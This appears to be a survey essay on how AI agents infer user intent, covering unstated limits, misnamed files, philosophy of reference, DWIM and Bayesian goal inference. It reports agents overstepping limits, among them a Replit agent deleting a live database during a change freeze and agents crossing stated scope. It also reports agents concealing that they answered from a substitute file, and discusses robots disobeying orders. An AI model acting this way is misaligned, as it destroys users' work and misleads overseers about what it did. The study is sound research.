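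A capable checker can apply a limit of that sort from general knowledge, as a new colleague would, but it can't know that a particular user wants all but one component left alone. The most it can do is notice that the request doesn't address the point, then block the action or ask. Blocking every time a request leaves something unstated can also block authorized actions, which made up 217 of the 360 actions in the original runs.

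The replayed actions give a rough estimate of how much of the error came from leaving the limits unstated. Under the original requests, the three checkers allowed 121 of the 143 out-of-scope actions. With the limits stated, they allowed 26, counting the first of the two Codex runs. Stating the limits therefore eliminated about four in five of the misses, and most of the rest can fairly be blamed on the checkers. Compliance in *AM-Bench* also includes rules that the request no longer stated, so its 73-point drop measures how much agents depend on being told a rule rather than how readily they disobey one.

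### Understanding a limit or matching its text

Qu and colleagues suspect that once a prompt declares the permitted scope, the agent stops working out boundaries and merely matches the text of the declaration. Their evidence is that agents overreach less when the declaration is present. But an agent that understood the declaration would also overreach less, so this result doesn't favor either explanation.

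Changing the words while keeping the meaning is a better test. Beno replaced the names of commands, tools and files in his rule examples with general descriptions. The ten strongest models caught the same share of hazards as before, to within half a percentage point, while six weaker ones lost 2 to 10 points. The stronger models evidently didn't rely on the names, but the examples still contained some verbal cues, such as the verb "push".

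In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the action the same and changed the evidence about permission. For example, a refund might be covered by an active grant of permission in one version and a withdrawn grant in another. A checker that reacted only to the presence of permission language would allow both. Two of the eight checkers they tested judged all 160 cases correctly. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 permitted ones. On a second test, built from public examples of access policies, one of the two checkers with perfect scores refused 174 of 767 permitted requests. In one of those refused requests, a person who had submitted an expense claim was entitled to see it only through two other roles, and the checker missed the connection.

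Models in the experiment by Yang and colleagues also had to do more than spot a phrase, because the added sentences gave conditions and never listed the permitted objects. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's identifier, which has no words in common with "owned by alex". With the limits stated but no tool outputs, models in the common procedure missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, about as many as without the limits (55%). When they could also read the outputs, which show who owns each job, they missed 4%. They had to find the job, look up its owner and check whether that was the permitted one. This is applying a rule, although the last step still only compares two names. A limit such as "nothing that anyone still needs" would be a harder test.

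These results are evidence against simple text matching in strong models, but they don't rule it out in weaker ones. Even a model that understands a limit may not obey it. In the reruns with no out-of-scope actions, an agent could finish every task within the limits. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested security agents on tasks where the only way to reach the goal was to cross the stated limits, and models crossed them in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) recounts how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

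An agent can also lose a limit during a long task, because many agents replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary that may omit it. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents never broke the limits when the summary kept them. When the summary left them out, the agents still knew the goal but broke the limits in 87% of cases.

Yang and colleagues derived the sentences they added from the reference answers, so the sentences were complete. Users will seldom manage that, because they may forget a limit or state one wrongly. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) lists the effect of such errors as an open question. Partial statements may be a particular risk. Under Grice's maxim of Quantity, someone who writes "delete the finished branches, but only mine" seems to have thought about limits and named the one that matters. An agent might therefore delete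 one of the user's own branches that a colleague is still working from, and do so more confidently than if the user had stated no limits.

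## Users who name the wrong thing

A folder contains report-v2.docx, an old draft of a report, and report-v3.docx, the version with this week's work. A user wants an agent to delete the old draft.

Suppose the user types "delete report-old.docx", but the folder has no file of that name. An agent that looks in the folder may work out that the user means report-v2.docx and propose to delete it. A lexical grounding check blocks this helpful correction if it searches only the request, because the user never typed "report-v2".

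A user might mistype a filename and enter "delete report-v3.docx", the file that holds this week's work. The proposed call matches the request exactly, so a check against the literal wording allows it and the agent deletes the file.

A user can also name the file they mean and still ask for the wrong thing. Suppose someone who needs room for a 4-gigabyte video types "delete report-v2.docx", but the draft takes up only 40 kilobytes. The check allows the deletion, which frees almost no space. The agent again has to choose between following the words and doing something that would help.

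| What is wrong with the request | The call that follows the words | The call that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The name fits no file | Allowed, but it fails and changes nothing | Blocked |
| The name fits another file | Allowed, and it deletes this week's work | Blocked |
| The name is right, but deleting the file won't help | Allowed, and it achieves nothing | Blocked |

Counting the folder's list of files as a source would unblock the helpful calls, but, as with the three old branches, it would also unblock every other deletion in the folder.

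### Why a name that fits another file is the most dangerous

If the name matches no file, the command returns an error. If the deletion frees too little space, the video doesn't save and the user soon finds out. But if the name matches another file, the command succeeds and nothing signals a mistake. Checking the name against a list of valid file names doesn't catch the error, because report-v3.docx exists, and a provenance label correctly traces the name to the user's message. (In the "cancel my job" incident, the agent chose the name itself, so a checker could have questioned the choice.) The agent then reports that it has deleted report-v3.docx. The user, who believes they typed "v2", may not notice the "3" and may discover the loss days later.

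Whether a request with a mistyped name fails with an error or causes a loss depends partly on how people name things. In a folder that holds report-v1 to report-v9, any wrong digit from 1 to 9 matches another real file, but if people name their files after the contents, most slips match no file. Tickets, servers and software releases often have numbers that differ by one digit, so in technical work it is easy to make a slip that points to the wrong item.

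A model that reads the whole request can catch a user naming the wrong thing only if it has a clue. "Delete the old draft, report-v3.docx" provides one because the description and the name disagree, but "Delete report-v3.docx" doesn't. The agent might notice that somebody edited the file an hour ago, but people also delete recent work on purpose, so a checker that stopped every such deletion would often be wrong.

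### What a wrong name refers to

Philosophers have long disputed what a speaker refers to with a description that doesn't fit. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, imagines a party guest who sees an interesting-looking person with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" Even though the glass contains only water, the guest has asked about a particular man, and somebody who knows him can answer. In a second case, the chairman of the local Teetotalers Union hears that a man is drinking a martini at the union's annual party, and asks his informant the same question. The chairman has nobody particular in mind, so if no one is drinking a martini, he has asked about no one and the question has no straightforward answer.

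Donnellan calls the guest's use of the description *referential* and the chairman's *attributive*. The guest uses the description to point somebody out, and another description would have worked just as well. The chairman means whoever fits the description.

The distinction applies to orders too. Someone says "Bring me the book on the table", and the only book in the room is beside the table. If the speaker had that book in mind, the hearer can bring it and ask whether it is the one they meant. But the speaker may instead have just heard that somebody put a book on a prized antique table, where nothing should be put, and want whatever book is there removed. If there is no book on the table, the hearer cannot obey the order, and bringing the one beside it would not help.

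A user who types "delete the biggest file in this folder" may be thinking of last month's video, which is in fact the second biggest. Another user may type the same words and mean whichever file is biggest. Only the first user wants the video deleted. Donnellan argues that the sentence alone doesn't determine which of these a speaker means. The speaker's beliefs don't determine it either, since a user can be sure that the video is the biggest file and still mean "whichever is biggest". Kronfeld (1988), in *Donnellan's Distinction As An Adequacy Test For A Referring Model*, brought the distinction into AI research as a test for computer models of how people refer to things.

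Saul Kripke's reply separates what the words refer to from what the speaker refers to. In *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks what Jones is doing, and the other answers that he is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still belongs to Jones, so Jones is its *semantic reference*. But both people were talking about the man they could see, so the *speaker's reference* is Smith. Kripke treats the martini case the same way. The guest referred to the man with the water, but that didn't change the meaning of the phrase "the man drinking a martini". People would make such mistakes even in a language whose descriptions, by stipulation, applied only to what fitted them, so the mistakes don't show that English descriptions have two meanings.

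In Kripke's terms, the semantic reference of "report-v3.docx" is the file with that name in the folder, which holds this week's work, and the speaker's reference is the old draft. A lexical grounding check enforces the semantic reference, but the user cares about the old draft. Kripke's distinction describes this mismatch exactly, but it doesn't settle which file the agent should act on, and the agent has no direct access to what the user had in mind.

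*Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* (Smit, 2018) adds a third kind of reference that is closer to the agent's position. *Public reference* is the object that publicly available cues indicate the speaker means. If the user has just opened report-v2.docx, complained that it is out of date and then typed "delete report-v3.docx", the public reference is arguably v2. If the user typed the request with no lead-up, all the cues point to v3. Any careful assistant would delete v3 in the second situation, and the user, who meant v2, would still lose their work.

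Donald Davidson's essay *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986) deals with people who use the wrong word. Its title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in Sheridan's play *The Rivals*, who says "a nice derangement of epitaphs" when she means a nice arrangement of epithets. Audiences understand her, although no dictionary supports their interpretation. Davidson explains this with two theories that a hearer holds about a speaker's words. The *prior theory* is how the hearer expects to interpret the speaker, and the *passing theory* is how the hearer does interpret the words on this occasion. Communication succeeds when the hearer's passing theory is the one the speaker intended, whatever the words normally mean.

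If a user calls reports "invoices" and asks an agent to delete "the old invoice", the agent should therefore delete the old report, provided the folder contains no invoices and the user plainly means the report. A passing theory may last no longer than the conversation, so it would be a mistake to add "invoice" to a permanent list of synonyms for "report". Next month the folder may contain real invoices. Davidson's account doesn't help with the user who typed "v3" by accident, because that user meant to write something else and the message contains no clue to what it was.

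### What the law does with a false description

Wills and contracts sometimes contain wrong names, and courts have to decide what to do about them. Roman law upheld a legacy even if the testator got the recipient's name wrong, as long as the recipient's identity was clear. The maxim for such cases is *falsa demonstratio non nocet*, "a false description does no harm". Lawyers often add *cum de corpore constat*, "when the thing itself is certain".

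A German court applied this principle to a contract that two traders made in 1916 for about 214 barrels of "Haakjöringsköd". Both believed that this Norwegian word meant whale meat, but it means shark meat, and the barrels contained shark meat. The authorities seized the meat in Hamburg, and the buyer sued. In 1920 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, held that the contract was for whale meat because both parties had meant whale meat. The seller had therefore supplied the wrong goods, although they matched the written word exactly and would have passed a lexical grounding check.

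The principle has limits that matter for agents. Both traders had made the same mistake, so they agreed about the goods and only the label was wrong, but when a user types "v3" for "v2", the agent doesn't share the mistake.

An exact name is also hard to override. In a 1915 House of Lords case, a Scottish testator had left money to "the National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children", the exact name of a society based in London. A separate Scottish society did the same work in Scotland, and there were signs that he had meant that one, including his gifts to other Scottish charities. The Lords gave the money to the London society, holding that an accurate name prevails unless there is strong evidence that the testator meant somebody else.

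In the folder example, these rules would let an agent correct the name "report-old.docx" if the user could have meant only one file. They would require it to use "report-v3.docx" as written unless the context strongly indicated v2. But a court hears both sides before deciding and can order one of them to pay, while an agent decides in seconds and may be unable to restore what it deletes.

### When the named thing won't do the job

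In *When Kids Know Better* (2013), Alia Martin and Kristina Olson tested how young children respond to requests that would defeat their own purpose. An adult who needed an object for a task asked a three-year-old for a particular one. Sometimes the object she requested would not work, such as a damaged cup when she wanted to pour water, and a working one of the same kind lay nearby. The children tended to ignore the request and give her the working object. When the requested object worked, they generally gave her that one.

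The researchers also checked whether the children were just avoiding broken things. When the damage didn't affect the adult's purpose, the children were much more willing to hand the object over. Even at three, they seem to have considered whether the object suited the task, and so treated the request as a means to an end.

This is some evidence that people expect a helper to consider what they want as well as what they say, but substitution was unusually safe in this setting. The adult could see which cup she had received and refuse it, and both cups were there for her to use. An agent that deleted an old video instead of the 40-kilobyte draft would free the space, but without the user's permission. Telling the user that the draft is tiny and that deleting the video would free enough space would be the equivalent of handing over the undamaged cup.

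Software users often include a wrong diagnosis in a request. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug report about a function that scores how well a program sorts items into categories. The user wanted an average over selected categories but got an average over all of them, and reported that this happened whenever the selection included category 0. The function actually ignored every selection. The agent accepted the user's explanation and wrote a special rule for category 0, which left the real fault in place.

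To test this, the researchers took bug reports that at least three of five models had already solved. A language model added two or three sentences to each, blaming the bug on something plausible but wrong. An agent worked on the altered report until it had gathered the relevant information, and the researchers stopped the run just before it acted. Each tested model received the same history and chose the next step. A language model judged whether the tested model had resisted the false diagnosis, wavered or accepted it.

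Of the 11 models with complete results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted the diagnosis least often, in 20% of cases, and Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest, most often, in 49%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better. The rates are also rough, because the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers on about three quarters of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark, and it counted an empty response as acceptance. The published results don't include the same frozen steps without the false diagnosis, so some of the wrong steps may have had another cause.

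In these tasks, the user asked for a repair and offered a diagnosis to help, so acting on the wrong diagnosis did not follow the instruction. An agent that fixes the real fault does what the user asked, but one that keeps the report-v2.docx draft and deletes a video does not. A checker that searched the request for words that supported an edit would have had trouble, because the wrong edit mentioned category 0 and the right one didn't.

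### DWIM and its wrong guesses

Programmers were arguing about automatic correction long before language models existed. In the late 1960s Warren Teitelman built a feature called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", into a version of the Lisp programming language. It later became a well-known part of Interlisp, the system he and his colleagues developed at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

Lisp normally stopped with an error when it reached a word it didn't recognize. DWIM instead compared the unknown word with words that would have made sense there. If one was close enough, DWIM substituted it and the program continued. It allowed for common typing errors, such as swapped or doubled letters, or an 8 typed instead of an opening bracket because the user hadn't held down shift.

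Users could run DWIM in "cautious" mode, where it asked for approval before making a correction, or in "trusting" mode, where it made many corrections without asking and displayed what it had done. If it asked about a spelling correction and the user didn't answer within a set number of seconds, it normally made the correction. Teitelman and Larry Masinter defended the approach in *The Interlisp Programming Environment* (1981). They wanted users to feel they were conversing with the system, and thought it should not interrupt users to make them correct something obvious.

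Critics complained that DWIM was tuned to Teitelman's own typing mistakes and mangled other people's, and some said the letters stood for "Damn Warren's Infernal Machine".

The best-known complaint appears in the *Jargon File*, a dictionary of programmers' slang and folklore. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox. The editor there marked its backup files with a dollar sign at the end of the name, and a programmer who needed disk space typed "delete *$" to remove all of them. There were none, so DWIM reported no match, interpreted the command as "delete *", and began to delete every file on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. The story may be exaggerated, but it describes a real weakness of the method.

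In Donnellan's terms, the programmer used "*$" attributively: he meant whatever backup files there were and had no particular files in mind. No files fit the description, so there was no misnamed thing for DWIM to find, and it should have done nothing. Instead, it treated a correct request with an empty result as a misspelling. An agent risks the same mistake whenever it assumes that a search with no results must contain an error.

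DWIM also ran only when an error occurred. If a user mistyped one valid name as another, Lisp raised no error and DWIM did not run, so it offered no protection against the most dangerous kind of misnaming.

### How recent agents handle names that don't fit

Language models make similar substitutions. In another part of *MIRAGE-Bench*, users of business software ask for things that don't exist. One user asks the agent to sort a list of incidents by "Company eye", a column name that a program had made up from random words. An agent based on GPT-4o opened the list of available columns, found no "Company eye" and selected "Company". It could have used the software's action for telling the user that the task was impossible.

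Across all the impossible tasks, the 11 models with complete results carried on as if the task were possible in 41% to 65% of cases. These figures include clicking on invented buttons and skipping the impossible step, so the rate of substitution alone is lower. The random names also make the test a little artificial, because no guess about what the user meant could be right. A real user who types a wrong column name usually has an actual column in mind, and a good guess might please them.

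In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked at what agents do when the user names the right file but the agent can't open it. The user asks a question and says that one attached file, such as a slide presentation, contains the answer. The agent has no working tool for that type of file, but the same folder holds a plain text file with a similar name and material that seems to answer the question. An honest agent would say that it couldn't read the requested file, whether or not it used the text file.

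In 54% of cases on average, the 11 models answered from the similar file without mentioning the problem. The rate was 2.5% for Llama 3.1 405B, 42.5% for GPT-5, 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 90% for GLM-4.5. In some recorded runs, the agent switched from a document marked "FINAL" or "OFFICIAL" to another file and presented the second file's figures as if they came from the first.

The researchers call this deception, but they define it only as a report that describes more success than the agent achieved, so the result reveals little about why the agents did it. A lexical grounding check could detect the switch, since the second file's name is not in the request. A checker such as auto mode would not examine the call, because it lets an agent read files freely.

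Guo and colleagues then told three of the models not to guess or simulate, and to report any anomaly promptly. Concealment fell from 64% to 25% in the first model, from 83% to 50% in the second, and from 78% to 30% in the third. These figures combine several of the file-reading tests, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they include the test with the similar file. Telling a model to report problems therefore helps a good deal, but it isn't enough for a user who must know which file an answer came from.

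Agents do better when the right target exists and the user just calls it something other than its official name. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 220 tasks on real websites, 77 of which required matching everyday words to a site's own labels. In one, set on the US National Weather Service site, the user asks whether any "storm warning board" is active around Oklahoma City. The site has no such board, so the agent has to connect the phrase with the site's alerts, warnings, watches and advisories.

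| Models tested | Right label, English tasks | Right label, Korean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Three commercial models | 87.7% | 75.2% |
| Three smaller open models | 67.5% | 36.8% |

The English and Korean tasks used different websites, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure the models' command of the two languages. The commercial models were fairly recent and were tested in May 2026.

Agents that found the right label did not always check what was behind it. On the English tasks of this type, the commercial models gave an answer that seemed to complete the task in 79% of runs on average, but in only 56% had they also seen all the required evidence and kept to it in the answer. This matters for the weather request because the agency uses "watch" to mean that dangerous weather is possible and "warning" to mean that it is happening or about to happen. A user who says "warning" may want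 to hear about both, so here too the user's word names something real but narrower than what they have in mind. An agent that looked only for the exact word could truthfully report no warnings during a tornado watch.

### Silent correction, announced correction and asking

An agent that suspects a wrong name can correct it silently, correct it and tell the user, or ask first. If a silent correction is wrong, the user gets the wrong result and believes it is the right one. Someone who receives last year's figures under this year's file name has no reason to check them and may pass them on to others. Even if the correction is right and the user gets what they wanted, they still believe that report-old.docx exists and may use the name again.

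Announcing the correction takes only one sentence, such as "There is no report-old.docx, so I opened report-v2.docx," and removes the user's false impression. This suits actions that the user can easily reverse or ignore. It protects poorly against a mistaken deletion, because the user reads the announcement after the file is gone. The programmer in the DWIM story saw what the system had assumed and still lost files. Users can also miss an announcement among the many lines that an agent writes during a long task.

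Asking is safer when the action is hard to undo, but it interrupts the user. Donnellan's hearer made the interruption less disruptive by bringing the book from beside the table and then asking whether it was the right one. Similarly, an agent can often open the likely file, prepare the change, and ask just before the irreversible step. If the request was to delete report-old.docx, the agent would ask whether the user means report-v2.docx and show that file's date and first line.

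None of the three helps if the agent doesn't suspect a mistake, and it usually won't when the name fits another file. A routine confirmation may not help either. "Delete report-v3.docx?" repeats the name the user already believes is right, and many users will approve it without looking. "Delete the report you edited at 11:40 today?" describes the same file without using its name, so a user who meant the old draft is more likely to notice the mistake. The agent can also move the file to a trash folder instead of erasing it, so the user can still recover it if neither of them notices the mistake that day.

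## Inferring what a user wants

To correct a wrong name or supply a missing limit, an agent has to infer what the user wants from incomplete evidence. This includes the words of the request, what users in this position usually want, and anything this user has said or done before. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives how much weight each piece of evidence should have.

### Bayes' rule and the old branches

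Suppose a user who types "clean up old branches" has one of two intents. They want the agent to delete old branches only on their own machine ("local only"), or both there and on the team's server ("local and remote"). For an intent *m* and words *w*, Bayes' rule is

P(*m* | *w*) = P(*w* | *m*) × P(*m*) / Σ P(*w* | *m*′) × P(*m*′)

- P(*m*), the *prior*, is the probability of the intent before the agent reads the request.
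- P(*w* | *m*), the *likelihood*, is the chance that a user with that intent would choose these words.
- P(*m* | *w*), the *posterior*, is the probability of the intent after the agent has read the request.
- The sum covers every intent *m*′ under consideration, so that the posteriors add up to 1.

In this invented example, 80% of users who want a cleanup want it only on their own machine. Half of them would use these four words, and the rest would add something like "on my laptop". Users who want the server included have more reason to mention it, so only 30% of them would use the same four words.

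| Intent | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Local and remote | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Each posterior is the product in its row divided by 0.46, the sum of the two products. Most of the confidence in "local only" comes from the prior. The request raises its probability only from 0.80 to 0.87, because both kinds of user might well choose these words.

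An earlier remark can matter much more. Suppose the user wrote ten minutes ago that the server's branch list was getting ridiculous. If 5% of "local only" users would say this, compared with 40% of the others, then using the old posteriors as priors gives new posteriors of 0.45 for "local only" and 0.55 for "local and remote".

That calculation assumes the remark doesn't affect how the user words the request, but someone who has just complained about the server may see no need to mention it again. If the chance that a "local and remote" user would choose the short wording rose from 0.3 to 0.5, the posteriors would be 0.33 and 0.67.

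Both intents include deleting the local branches, so the agent can delete those. With posteriors of 0.45 for deleting only the local branches and 0.55 for deleting the server's branches too, deleting the server's branches would go against the user's wishes in 45 of 100 such conversations. A checker that allowed any action the user more likely than not wanted would allow all 45 of those deletions.

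### Why a speaker chose these words

The likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.3 were guesses. The Rational Speech Act model calculates likelihoods from an assumption about how people choose words. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, assume that speakers try to be informative. A word that fits fewer objects tells the listener more, so the speaker chooses it more often:

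P(*w* | *r*, *C*) = (1/|*w*|) / Σ (1/|*w*′|)

*r* is the object the speaker means, *C* is the set of objects in view, and |*w*| is the number of those objects the word fits. The sum covers all the words that fit *r*.

Suppose a project has an old merged branch, an old unfinished branch, and a new branch. The user can say only "the old branch" or "the merged branch". "Old" fits two branches and "merged" fits one, so a user who means the merged branch says "old" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. A user who means the unfinished one has to say "old". If both old branches were equally likely beforehand, "the old branch" means the unfinished one with probability 3/4. This calculation quantifies Grice's reasoning about what a cooperative speaker would otherwise have said.

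Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people, who each saw three objects that differed in two respects, such as color and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object, and their bets had a correlation of 0.98 with the calculated likelihoods. A second group was told only that a speaker had used an unknown word, and bet on which object the speaker meant. The researchers used these bets as the prior because they had no way to calculate one. A third group was told the word, such as "blue", and bet on the object.

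The prior alone barely predicted the third group's bets (0.19), but the prior and the likelihoods together predicted them very well (0.99, or 0.87 without the cases the model predicted with certainty). This is strong evidence for the model in a setting with three objects and a few words, but a user's request to an agent has far more possible meanings and wordings.

### Instructions as evidence about goals

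Robotics researchers reached a similar view. They usually use a *reward function*, which scores outcomes, to tell a robot what to do, and a badly written one can produce behavior that nobody wanted.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, θ. Only the person knows θ, so the robot has to learn what the reward function is. The paper proves that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the current situation and its posterior over θ.

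The game also gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, making two staples has the highest immediate value. But a robot that expects people to maximize immediate value would infer a clear preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each instead, their own two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

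Users can also choose their words to suit the agent, so the likelihoods depend on what users believe about it. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) starts from the idea that people's stated goals reflect their beliefs about the robot and leave out what they assume it already knows. A programmer who thinks the agent can't reach the server has no reason to type "on my laptop". If such beliefs raised the probability of the short wording among "local only" users from 0.5 to 0.9, the posterior probability of "local only" would rise from 0.87 to 0.92.

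Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply the same thinking to reward functions that a designer has already written. A robot should treat the written function as evidence of the intended one, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular function is proportional to

exp(β × *V*)

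where *V* is how good the resulting behavior would be, by the designer's true preferences, *in those situations*. The number β expresses how reliably the designer picks a good function.

In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function doesn't penalize lava. A robot that follows the function literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest route. A robot that uses the model reasons that a function with a lava penalty would have led to the same behavior on Alice's lava-free ground, so the missing penalty isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

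Inference alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, because a robot that maximized its *average* estimate of the reward would ignore its uncertainty. The researchers' robot instead plans for the worst of the plausible reward functions. In simple simulations, it reliably avoided lava. It also did better than the literal robot when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, although every method had more trouble when Alice's reward function relied on a program that classified the terrain. The drawback of planning for the worst is that the robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

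The same reasoning applies when a user who has always worked alone asks an agent to "delete the finished branches". While nobody else is on the project, a rule that spares colleagues' branches deletes the same branches as a rule that doesn't. If someone else has since joined, the user's silence about colleagues is weak evidence that the agent may delete their branches.

### Combining words with actions

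A user who has spent five minutes deleting branches on their laptop by hand, and then types "clean up old branches", has given the agent a second kind of evidence. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, combine the two. Their system, CLIPS, assumes that the person has a goal *g* and a plan π for both the person and the assistant, acts on that plan, and sometimes puts part of it into words. In simplified form, the posterior is

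P(*g*, π | evidence) ∝ P(*g*, π) × Π P(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ, π) × P(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, π)

At each step *t*, *s*ₜ is the situation, *u*ₜ is what the person says and *a*ₜ is what they do. A planning program works out which actions would suit each goal, and a language model estimates how likely the person's words would be under each plan.

The researchers tested the system on 30 problems in a game where a person needs help with doors and keys to reach one of four gems, and on 25 problems in a simulated household. The table gives the average probability the system assigned to the person's true goal.

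| Evidence used | Keys game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the keys game, a blind guess would score 0.25, and human participants averaged 0.67. Actions alone were nearly useless there, but they helped a good deal when combined with the words.

The researchers also built assistants that interpreted each instruction literally, without considering the person's goal. In the keys game, the better assistant's plans included 54% of the helpful steps, compared with 97% for CLIPS, and it took about one and a half times as long to reach the goal.

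Some of the gain came from doing more than the person asked. In one problem, the person asks for one red key but needs two, and CLIPS fetches both. This is plainly helpful because the keys have no other use in the game, unlike freeing disk space by deleting a video nobody mentioned.

CLIPS can sometimes help without first identifying the person's goal. It picks the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain plausible. When a person asks it to unlock "the red door" and there are two red doors, it unlocks the one that leads to both of the gems the person might want.

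Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also identify an error an assistant can make when it learns from a shared history. If it counts its own past actions as evidence of the person's plan, it may conclude that the person doesn't need help because it has done nothing so far. A coding agent could similarly conclude that the user doesn't mind changes to the server because the agent has already made several. The researchers avoid this error by having the assistant infer the plan only from what the person says and does.

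### When inference does better than obedience

An agent that can infer what a person wants might do better by sometimes ignoring what the person says. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine when this is true in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their model, a person gives a robot one order per round, usually choosing a good action but sometimes making a mistake. The probability of each order *a* is proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)/β), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's true value to the person and a larger β means more mistakes.

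The best possible robot weighs the preferences a person might have by how likely each is, given the evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's expected reward is never lower than that of a robot that obeys every order. The two behave identically only if the person never makes a mistake. A single order may be a mistake, but a long series of orders reveals what the person values, and the robot can then recognize the mistakes.

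All this assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the features the person cared about disobeyed more often than it should have, and could end up with less reward than a robot that simply obeyed. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. A robot with such a model obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient one.

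When an agent understands fewer of a user's reasons, more of the user's instructions look like mistakes to it. For example, an agent might assume that programmers care about tidiness and disk space but not about their colleagues' work. It would then treat the instruction "leave the server alone" as a slip, because neither tidiness nor disk space explains it.

A robot can sometimes detect that its model is incomplete. In the paper's method, it obeys the first ten orders even when its model favors a different action. For each order, it also checks whether a model fitted to that order alone would have recommended the same action. With a sound model, the order and the recommendation nearly always match, so frequent disagreement suggests that something is missing, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this method recovered some of the lost reward when features were missing and did not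 reduce reward in the long run when they weren't.

The researchers conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Even their favorable result doesn't cover authorization, because the model scores only outcomes. A robot that does something its owner has forbidden still scores well if the owner likes the result.

### What tests of language models show

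Today's agents don't usually calculate a posterior explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can do so. In one test, models revised their beliefs during a game of Twenty Questions. In the other, they classified fictional proteins from a series of measurements, and the researchers could calculate the correct posterior for comparison.

The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning first. Recent reasoning models calculated the posteriors exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

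A strong model can therefore do the arithmetic in the branches example easily, but getting the inputs is hard. In the protein test, the researchers fixed the prior and defined how probable each measurement was for each class. An agent isn't told how likely a "local only" user is to type "clean up old branches".

Agents can also misread a request when it is reworded without changing its meaning. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *TAI3*, presents a program that searches for such cases. The program starts with a plain request to an agent that has tools for tasks such as banking or smart-home control, then rewrites it in ways that should preserve the intent. For example, the user might hesitate between two options before choosing one, or split a sum of money over two sentences. A small language model picks the versions most likely to cause errors, and the program tries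 up to five of them on the agent.

The tests covered 80 tools and three kinds of request: valid ones, impossible ones, and ones missing something essential. For valid requests, the program found at least one error in 51% to 83% of the situations it tried, depending on the model and the type of tool.

These rates count a failure whenever at least one of five attempts failed, and the wordings were chosen for their difficulty, so they are not error rates for ordinary use. GPT-4o-mini's rate averaged about 63% over the five types of tool, which would be about 18% per attempt if the attempts were independent. The three models in the main experiment are small and old by the standards of late 2026, but the program also found errors in stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

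The user's manner can have a similar effect. *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, by He, Kumar and colleagues, reports that agents performed much worse when simulated users became slightly more impatient, incoherent or skeptical. An impatient user leaves things out because they are in a hurry, so an agent that reads meaning into every omission will misunderstand them.

### Learning from corrections

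An agent that works with the same person for months can replace general assumptions with evidence about that person. Corrections are a good source of this evidence but often incomplete. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which programmers corrected a coding agent or clarified a request. In 135 of them (41%), the user pointed out a problem without saying what they wanted instead.

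LiveAsset therefore examines each correction together with the agent's work before and after it. In the paper's example, an agent drafts a review of a hair styler and the user asks how the product helps on busy mornings. The revised draft explains that drying and styling at once saves a step. LiveAsset compares the two drafts and infers that this user wants reviews to connect a product's features to daily routine. It stores that requirement with an explanation of when and why it applies. On later tasks, it gives the agent the relevant requirements and checks each result against them before delivery.

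The table shows scores from 0 to 1 with GPT-6 Luna as the agent. In the first three tests, the agent repeated a task on which simulated users had already corrected it. The score for these tests is the share of the revealed requirements it met. The last two tests used new but related tasks.

| Test | No history | Full record of earlier conversation | LiveAsset |
|---|---|---|---|
| π-Bench (research and reports) | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
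| PERMA (recommendations) | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
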